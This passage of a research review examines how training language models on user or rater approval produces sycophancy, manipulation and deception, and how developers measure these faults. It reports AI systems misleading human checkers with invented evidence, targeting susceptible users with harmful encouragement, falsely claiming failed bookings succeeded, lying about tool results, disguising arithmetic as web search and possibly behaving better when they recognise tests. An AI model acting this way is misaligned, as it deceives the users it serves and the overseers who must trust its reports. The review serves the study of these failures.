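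Checking that raters agree with one another doesn't remove a bias they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes this point about biases caused by shared working conditions, and it applies equally to a shared preference for responses that agree with the rater.

### Misleading raters and finding susceptible users

Raters also approve of wrong answers because they can't tell the answers are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes this worse. They trained two models of about seven billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long texts and the other to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one built from Chatbot Arena votes and one from human judgements of similar answers. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people in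 a pilot study had checked code with a few simple tests. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after the training, allowing three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% for questions with the specialised reward model, from 47% to 70% for questions with the Chatbot Arena reward model, and from 30% to 48% for programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for the wrong choice. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the students wrote.

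Wen and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. When the team trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which points to the flawed reward as the cause. People with more time or better tools might have caught more errors, but reviewers at a developer also work under time pressure, and a "vibe check" could easily miss this kind of fault.

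Ordinary users reveal far more about themselves than contractors do, and a model can use what they reveal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When its booking tool failed, it claimed the booking had gone through, because users who couldn't see the error rated that answer well.

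In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement in conversations that resembled therapy. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved badly with them, but appropriately with everyone else. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and a developer relying on average satisfaction would consider the update a success.

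The experiment's main weakness is that another language model simulated the users and invented their ratings. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the set-ups were unrealistic. The background descriptions for the susceptible 2% suggested that they were gullible, although the result held when the team removed that clue. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm when some users reward it, but the team did not estimate how many real users do.

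### Warmth, and competition for an audience

A developer may also want a friendly model for its own sake. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, isolated the effect of friendliness by training models without ratings. They had 3,667 answers from real conversations rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content, then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers. They compared each warmer model with its original version on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

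The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task, and the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. (The preprint's abstract gives a larger increase, of 10 to 30 points.) The difference grew to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, and it was largest, at about 12 points, when the user sounded sad. The warm models did almost as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer that ran only such tests would have noticed little.

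To check whether training itself had damaged the models, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold tone. The cold versions ranged from 3 points worse than the original models to 13 points better. Instructing the two models to be warm, without any training, also tended to increase errors, though less consistently. A later version of the study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 (University of Oxford, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, 2026). The study bears only indirectly on RLHF, but it suggests why the kind and candid answer in the opening example may be hard to get. Training these models to be kind made them less candid, even though the training answers were meant to keep their original content.

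Companies that use language models to sell things train for approval more directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated personas chose between pairs of messages, and the models were then trained on the preferred ones. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the personas' reasons for choosing. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems such as false product claims and disinformation.

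Harmful content became more frequent in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. In the best-known result, Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. The trained Qwen model won about 57.5% of its contests against the original. Llama's social media disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although its posts also became more popular. Misleading sales pitches stayed under 3% throughout.

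The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the paper's results show that the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the larger sales gain raised deception by 5.7%. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive while selling hardly any better, so better sales don't fully explain the rise in deception. Real people preferred the pitches Llama wrote after training to its original ones in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training gains carried over to human buyers, at least in that case.

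### Repairs tested in training

Several of these teams also tried to remove the fault, with mixed results. Sharma and colleagues added a dialogue to the reward model's instructions in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. In best-of-n sampling, the modified reward model selected more truthful answers than the original. This change is cheap because it needs no new ratings.

Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty that leaves the rest of the reward as it was. It subtracts a fixed amount, λ, from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

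λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if m₁ is smaller than m₀

In the example with the 60% preference, λ is 0.41, exactly the advantage that agreeing answers had, and the trained model agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training. Of all the ways to stop sycophancy from rising, this one changes the trained model least. The researchers did not test it, but they report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting an agreement score under best-of-n. OpenAI applied a similar idea when it used a sycophancy score as a reward signal for GPT-5.

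The penalty is difficult to apply because it needs a detector that can identify both when the model agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. Otherwise, the penalty also applies when the model agrees with true statements. Any detector makes mistakes, and training can exploit them, just as it exploits the errors of a reward model.

Williams and colleagues found this kind of problem in practice. When they mixed in standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the training total, scores on standard safety tests improved but harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations barely decreased. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch.

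Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that would lead an automatic judge to favour agreement. They trained one small Llama model on instructions that emphasised these values and another on instructions that played them down. After 1,000 steps, the first agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than the second. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. They recommend more representative raters and a better balance of training examples, but did not test whether this would make a model less sycophantic.

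No one seems to have measured how much any of these repairs lowers user ratings. Shapira and colleagues leave the comparison between their penalty and cruder methods to later work. In the opening example, a model that can only flatter or be blunt loses 0.4 in approval when w drops from 0.6 to 0.3. If training instead taught it the kinder answer, it would lose only 0.1, and w could stay where it was. That difference is large for a developer deciding whether to delay a release. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, models gained 6 to 14 points of approval with almost no gain in correctness, so an honest version of the same model might lose most of those points.

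### From laboratory models to products

Most of these experiments used models with three to eight billion parameters and a single reward signal. Outsiders don't know the weights of ChatGPT's many signals, so they can't tell whether its w is above or below the point where flattery earns the higher reward. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, but they compared only two sizes, both far smaller than current products. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective.

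Developers of production models can also stop a run, change a weight or add a signal when they see a problem, whereas Williams and colleagues kept training until user satisfaction stopped rising. But products have features, such as memory, that most of the experiments left out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with no further training and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. That is more than twice the effect of their training experiment, though the comparison is inexact because the two used different models. If a chatbot with memory becomes more flattering after an update, the ratings may be only part of the cause.

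A developer could separate these causes by training two copies of the same model, one with the user ratings and one without, and randomly assigning users to one of the copies, with memory on or off. Outsiders cannot run that experiment because they lack the training data and the users.

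## Experiments on whether users reward the harmful behaviour

A flattering chatbot is good for business only if people rate it highly, choose it over a candid one or keep coming back to it. If flattery drove them away, the developer would have a financial reason to fix it. To test this, researchers have to measure both how much people like a model and how well it serves them, but most experiments have measured only how much people like it.

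### Advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that measured both the harm sycophantic AI does and whether users reward it. Participants received AI advice about a conflict with someone else. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants, all in the United States.

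In two of the experiments, with 804 and 801 people, participants read about one of four disputes and imagined being the person describing it. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each time, the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but a version of GPT-4o from before the April 2025 update had taken the writer's side. Each participant read a randomly chosen reply that either supported the writer or agreed with the forum.

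In the remaining experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The flattering version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

In the two reading experiments, flattered participants felt 62% and 43% more in the right, and were 28% and 21% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. In the live experiment, the differences were 25% and 10%. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattering advice, compared with 75% after critical advice.

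Participants still preferred the flattering advice. They rated its quality 9–15% higher, trusted the model more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. The 13% is a difference in ratings, not in the number of people who would return. In the live experiment, the difference was about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and the researchers did not check whether anyone came back.

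The live experiment compared flattery with condemnation, so people may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being flattered. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral condition, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. One of the reading experiments did include a critical reply written in the kind tone of a close friend. In the 2025 version, flattering replies beat critical ones on intended reuse by 0.83 points when the replies sounded machine-like, and by 0.57 points less when they sounded warm. This suggests that a candid model could keep most of its users if it were kind. But the estimate was very uncertain, and the effect on reuse was no longer significant in the journal version, which corrected for testing several outcomes.

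The harm in the live experiment is also somewhat uncertain, because nobody outside the conversation judged who had been in the wrong, and a person who did nothing wrong may be right not to apologise. The reading experiments avoid this problem to the extent that one accepts the forum's verdicts.

Participants called the flattering model objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In the second reading experiment, those who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but the reply influenced both groups equally. These results support the earlier point that customers often can't tell when a chatbot is serving them badly.

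These results are compatible with those of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose raters favoured agreement most when they judged answers to their own false moral or interpersonal claims. People may reward flattery about their own conduct but not flattery in general.

### Chatbots trained for engagement

Companies can observe what users do, as well as what they say they will do. Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of training these chatbots for engagement. The researchers used GPT-J, a model far weaker than current ones, to write four possible replies to each message, and a reward model picked one. They tried reward models that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, accept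 the reply without asking for another, or both.

The researchers compared each chatbot that used a reward model with the same chatbot without one, in a 30-day retention test on groups of at least 10,000 new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
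| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% gain raises that to 13%. The reward that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back, so models can rank differently on two measures of engagement.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure harms. Their chatbot may have improved, since a reward model can filter out dull or confused replies. Their star-rating results support this explanation. Training the reward model to avoid one-star and two-star replies lengthened conversations by about 10%, while training it to find four-star replies made little difference.

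Meta's experiments came closer to testing for harm. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the Meta AI assistant with different weights on heart reactions, which users can add to a reply. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while the weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

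Users gave hearts 9.7% more often with the moderate weight and 28% more often with the high one. They give hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so the larger gain is roughly three more hearts per 10,000 replies. The tone of the replies became more positive and bubbly, and too much training on hearts could produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

Han and colleagues claim in their introduction that the gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but both scores fell in their results. Helpfulness fell further at the higher weight, while safety fell by a similar amount at both. The reward model for hearts also sometimes penalised proper refusals, because people rarely react warmly to a refusal. So users gave more hearts to models that scored worse on the company's own measures. The evidence is limited because those scores came from other AI models and separate test prompts,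 and they did not measure what happened to the users.

The longest series of tests covers Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them, eight of which Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024. The main reward came from trained annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Meta also used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up to help choose training examples.

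Each A/B test lasted seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. Meta measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how heavily users engaged with them (depth). Seven of the eight versions increased both, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%. Some of the gain came from new features, such as letting the characters generate images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%.

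The twelfth version failed, even though Meta's reward model rated its replies to users' prompts better than the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. This resembles the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found in the laboratory. The twelfth version also used far more emojis, which Meta later cut back. Users evidently don't reward ingratiating behaviour without limit.

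Nie and colleagues tracked refusals of harmless requests, preachy tone, formatting and failures to follow a character's instructions, and Meta tested each version for safety before deployment. None of the main measures they list covers sycophancy, loneliness or emotional dependence. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which they counted as an improvement. It may have been one, but the rise could also include more flattery. Other changes were clearly good for users. For example, characters broke their instructions in 26.6% of cases in the second version and 5.8% in the eighth.

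Meta noticed that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. A model trained directly on those ratings could learn to flatter, so Meta kept them out of the reinforcement learning itself. In OpenAI's A/B test, people preferred the April 2025 update of GPT-4o and returned to it more often, according to employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

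### Heavy use and worse outcomes

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how users fared. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or about 11 per person per day. The outcomes included loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In a separate part of the project, the researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users.

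Among other things, the trial randomly assigned people to use text or voice, because OpenAI worried that a more human voice might make users too attached. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice made no difference. They also report the project's best-known result, that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

The result about heavy use is a correlation, even though it comes from a project with a randomised trial, because participants decided how much to use the chatbot beyond what the study required. Heavy use may have made some people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The survey can't separate these explanations either. Researchers could tell them apart by limiting use for a randomly chosen half of heavy users and comparing how the two halves fare.

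The trial also didn't compare a flattering model with a candid one, so it can't show whether flattery makes people return to a model, or whether months of it would do more damage than the single conversation in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. In *Characterizing the spiral*, an observational study of more extreme behaviour, Moore and colleagues found that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions or told them they had grand significance.

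Heavy users affect the developer's incentive whichever explanation is right. If 5% of users each send 20 times as many messages as other users, they account for just over half of all messages. Chai's training data had one example for every reply, and Meta counted hearts per message, so both methods give heavy users influence far beyond their share of the user base. If those users are also the loneliest, a company may end up training its chatbot largely on the preferences of people who are doing badly, even if the chatbot didn't cause their problems.

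### Asking users again later

Users can give a thumbs-up within seconds and an A/B test at Meta takes a week, but bad advice about a friendship or a business may take months to cause harm. Cheng and colleagues asked for ratings immediately after the advice. Researchers could ask the same people a month later whether they had made peace with the other person and still thought the advice was good. If the preference for flattery had disappeared by then, developers could use later ratings to correct the early ones.

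Such a check would be cheap in money. Suppose half of users say a month later that the advice was good, and the developer wants to detect a difference of three percentage points between two models. A common rule for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share who approve and d is the difference to detect. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.03, each group needs about 4,400 people. Cheng and colleagues paid $4 for a 20-minute session, and at that price the two groups would cost about $36,000 in total. If one person in ten answered the follow-up, the developer would have to contact about 89,000 people, which is easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

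The greater drawback is the time this takes. Between August 2024 and April 2025, Meta deployed a new version of its characters about every five weeks, so waiting 30 days for users' later opinions would take up most of the time between versions. In a race between developers, the wait would also add to the cost of delay, C.

Irvine and colleagues called retention expensive to measure, because a developer has to keep the same chatbot running for the whole period. They usually tested retention only for reward models that had set a new record for conversation length. The reward model that lengthened conversations by 3.6% would probably have failed that first test, although it raised retention twice as much as the one that lengthened them by 23.6%. Developers who use a quick measure to decide which models get a slower test can therefore discard the better model.

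Using later opinions to train a model is harder than using them to check one. Han and colleagues needed a million examples for their reward model, which would cost $4 million at $4 each. Standard RLHF also relies on comparing two answers, but someone who follows one piece of advice never finds out how the other would have turned out. Developers would have to randomly assign different advice to similar people and compare the groups.

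Feedback that takes a month to collect would also often be out of date, because the company would already have replaced the model it concerned. Nie and colleagues found that training on prompts from conversations with the latest model, rather than with earlier versions, increased depth of use by 10.6%.

A developer could ask a small sample of users for their later opinions and train a model to predict everyone else's. This approach worked well for heart reactions, where predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes across ten versions of Meta AI. But Han and colleagues warn that long-term outcomes such as retention can be much harder to predict.

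Users' later opinions of the advice can be wrong too. If a chatbot convinces someone that a quarrel was entirely a friend's fault, that person may lose the friend and still think the advice was good. Researchers who follow up with users should therefore also ask what happened, such as whether the friends are speaking again.

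## Measurements of harmful behaviour in deployed models

Experiments can show that a kind of training makes models flatter people, but measuring how often a deployed model does so requires examining real conversations. Developers hold nearly all of these conversations, so the main published rates come from developers studying their own models.

### Forecasting faults before a release

OpenAI tests a candidate model by having it write new replies in place of an older model's in recent conversations, a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the procedure. The team draws a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and has the candidate write its replies. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader, another language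 model with written instructions, checks them for each fault on a fixed list. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with it and compares the rates.

The list has 20 categories, from hate and sexual content to lying about what a tool returned. Two concern vulnerable users: encouraging harmful dependence on the chatbot, and reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. None covers everyday flattery, such as praise for a bad business plan, so the published forecasts leave out the fault most closely tied to training on approval. Adding a category for flattery would mostly require writing another grader.

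The team measures the error of a forecast as a ratio:

error = the larger of (forecast / observed) and (observed / forecast)

The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that actually occurs in 15 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 10 or 22.5 per 100,000. The conversations came from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

For a release decision, it may matter more whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's older tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three successive releases and nine kinds of prohibited content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases and the older tests in 7, about as many as guessing would. OpenAI says it was using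 the older tests for launch decisions.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the older tests. Three of their six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed any test prompt and the researchers counted the tie as a miss. Without those three cases, the older tests score 7 out of 10 and the other method 9 out of 10. Still, extremist content did become more common with GPT-5.1 and again with GPT-5.4, and the older tests could not have detected either increase because every model passed them. For help with violent crime, the older test wrongly indicated that GPT-5.1 would be worse than GPT-5. Its failure rate rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

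Models can also distinguish many tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from a test. It labelled 99–100% of transcripts from several standard test suites as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would look safer in those suites than it is.

GPT-5.4 provided the strictest trial. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) included forecasts when the model came out in March. The researchers then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts in April, before looking at what had happened in use. These are six of the 20 results, in faulty replies per 100,000:

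| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

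The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. Over all 20 faults, though, it did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 faults, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed most, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change. The revision in April didn't always improve the forecasts. For harassment, the estimate in the system card works out at about 47 per 100,000, and the revised forecast was 36.5, which was further from the observed rate of 63.4.

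In OpenAI's pre-release tests with simulated users, which covered emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, GPT-5.4 did better than earlier models. The deployment simulation also predicted a slight improvement on reliance. But among real users, GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy reliance at about two and a half times the rate of GPT-5.2. Some of this rise may have come from changes in the mix of users' conversations. Williams and colleagues found that fault rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next.

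### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 repeatedly did arithmetic in its browser and presented it as a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". This was the only new fault OpenAI found in ChatGPT over these releases. Users who see that a chatbot has used the web may assume its answer has a source, when the model has only done arithmetic.

The system card for GPT-5.4 labels the behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The behaviour is consistent with a reward that favoured using the browser whether or not the model had looked anything up, although Williams and colleagues don't identify the signal that caused it.

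The automated audit could have found the fault before the release. When the researchers later reran GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1 writing the replies, the audit detected the fault, even though GPT-5's own replies had not contained it. They consider this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. They also ran the audit after they knew about the fault. The method was not yet a regular part of release testing, since OpenAI described its use for GPT-5.4, four months after GPT-5.1, as a pilot.

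By then calculator hacking was a known problem, listed in the system card. The revised forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A forecast that the rate would stay at GPT-5.2's 11.0 would have been too low by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They suspect the software that generated the simulated replies, which they have since replaced, because it differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users.

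Tools are hard to simulate because a web page or a file may have changed since the original conversation. For coding work, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses and gave it access to the original session and the code as it stood at the time. When a model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% without that access. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used this method on its own employees' coding sessions, and GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

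This weakens the defence that nobody could have foreseen a fault, at least for fairly common faults, because a developer with an existing product can search its conversations for them. Rare faults are harder to rule out. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would catch any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, they could rule out only new faults more common than about one reply in 35,000. At a hundred million replies a day, a fault just below that limit would still occur nearly 3,000 times daily.

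The defence is also stronger when a new feature changes how people use the product, because old conversations can't contain those uses. Its strength depends too on what the developer claims not to have foreseen. OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking, so it could fairly say only that it did not expect the behaviour to triple with GPT-5.4.

### Conversations outside the sample

The simulation covers only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues studied the slower reasoning models but not the fast ones. They left out business accounts, people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Someone who wants to talk about a frightening belief or a failing marriage may well choose a temporary chat, so the observed rates could be too low for the faults that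 affect vulnerable people, though the published data can't show whether they are.

Another limit is that the candidate model writes only one reply, in a conversation where an older model wrote all the earlier ones. If the candidate would have drawn a user into a delusion over forty messages, the test doesn't reproduce that conversation. In early trials the team simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. Neither the single-reply nor the multi-turn version covers dependence that builds up over months.

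### How many users are in distress

Other figures measure how many users are in difficulty, regardless of how the model replied. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a typical week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT.

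ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. The three groups overlap, so their numbers can't be added together. The weekly figures also don't give a yearly total, because that depends on whether the same people show these signs each week. The percentages are lower when counted by message, with signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, suicidal thoughts in 0.05% and heightened attachment in 0.03%.

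Detection errors matter a great deal when the signs being detected are so rare. In an invented example, 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector finds 80% of them, or 0.04% of all users. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, the total matches the published 0.07%, but more than two in five of the flagged users are false alarms. The true number would be 400,000 users, of whom the detector missed 80,000. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that later figures might not be comparable.

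Even a perfect count of users in crisis would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill, because any chatbot with 800 million users will talk to a great many people in crisis. Nor would the rate show whether ChatGPT contributed to a particular death, which is the question in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

The developer controls how the model answers vulnerable users. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update had cut unsatisfactory replies in real use by about 65% in conversations about severe mental illness and about suicide, and by about 80% where users showed signs of emotional reliance. It did not publish the rates of unsatisfactory replies, so an 80% cut could mean a fall from 50 per 1,000 such conversations to 10, or from 5 to 1.

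The improvement has not been steady since. On OpenAI's fixed tests for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-5.2, which replaced it a month later. The rate of encouraging reliance was then higher with GPT-5.4. That rate covers only the reasoning models and counts replies instead of users, so it doesn't directly update the October figures, but it shows that a fix in one version may not carry over to the next.

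### Conversations that users may regret

Anthropic has looked for subtler harm in its own product. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for ones that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment, and they mostly measured the potential for it, because a transcript rarely shows what a user did next or what that user values.

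Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day if a large chatbot had a hundred million conversations daily, as the researchers assume. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up around 40% of all use. A developer that looks only at its overall average could easily miss a problem concentrated in one kind of conversation.

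Claude distorted users' beliefs most often by sycophantically agreeing with them, and seldom by making up false information. Typically a user asked whether a suspicion was true, for instance that relatives or the government were watching them, and Claude emphatically confirmed it. The user then returned with a larger version of the claim. In other conversations, Claude labelled users' partners abusive or narcissistic after hearing only the user's side, or wrote messages to partners that users sent word for word.

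In 0.048% of conversations, roughly 700 in the sample, the transcript showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on it. People cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships and confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. In another 0.018%, people had acted on Claude's advice or sent messages it had written, and showed signs, often regret, that this went against their own values. Sharma and colleagues think both rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

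In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, which bears directly on a developer's incentives. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the pattern reversed in some cases. Sharma and colleagues also used invented prompts to test a reward model that Anthropic-style training might use, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

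The ratings agree with what Cheng and colleagues found when they randomly assigned people to flattering or critical advice, but the ratings are weaker evidence that agreeable replies cause approval. People may give a thumbs-up more readily in personal conversations than in technical ones, whatever the chatbot says. Someone who already believes in a conspiracy may also be more likely both to get an agreeable answer and to give it a thumbs-up. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to vary the reply while keeping the user and subject the same.

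Among rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Those models may have caused the increase, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed, or users may have come to trust Claude with more of their private lives. The researchers don't attribute the increase to any model.

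Their definition also includes many cases where the model isn't at fault. A person who asks for help with every decision counts towards the rate even if the advice is sound, and some people may be glad to have a difficult letter written for them. Anthropic maintains that Claude's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. That may well be true even if thousands of conversations a day are harmful.

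### Comparing one company's model with another's

Buyers can't use these numbers to find the least sycophantic chatbot. OpenAI counts faulty replies, while Anthropic counts conversations with a potential for harm. The companies also use different definitions and graders, and their users differ. Anthropic's 0.076% equals 76 per 100,000 conversations, which can't be meaningfully compared with the 5.2 per 100,000 replies in which GPT-5.4 reinforced delusions.

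An independent audit avoids this problem by giving every model the same prompts and using the same grader, but it needs prompts that resemble real use. Williams and colleagues tested one source, WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had three of OpenAI's models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with the rates later seen in use. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's recent private data.

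The public conversations were less useful for ranking models. Predictions based on them correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time. If an audit of four products were about that reliable, around two of its six pairwise rankings would be wrong. Comparisons between companies could be less reliable, since WildChat came from ChatGPT's users and may not resemble the way people use Claude or Gemini. They could also be more reliable if the products differ more than successive versions of GPT-5 do. Sycophancy is also harder to audit because the grader must identify when the user is wrong.

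A published ranking of models by sycophancy is best read as a result about the prompts it used. A gap between models is worth taking seriously only if it is large and holds up across several sets of prompts, especially since companies update their models every few weeks and their apps may add memory or hidden instructions that are absent when an auditor tests the model directly.

### When models grade models

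No team of people could read 1.5 million conversations, and privacy rules out showing most of them to strangers. OpenAI therefore used GPT-5 to grade GPT-5's successors. Anthropic used one Claude model to discard plainly irrelevant conversations and another to rate the rest. If human feedback has trained a model to agree warmly with users, a related model used as a grader may not flag that agreement as a problem.

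Checking the forecasts after release doesn't remove this problem. If a grader misses half of all replies that encourage dependence, it will do so in both the simulation and real use, so the forecast can match the measured rate exactly when both are half the true rate. Some of OpenAI's graders also rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If a later model wrote out less of its reasoning, its measured rate of deception could fall even if it deceived people just as often.

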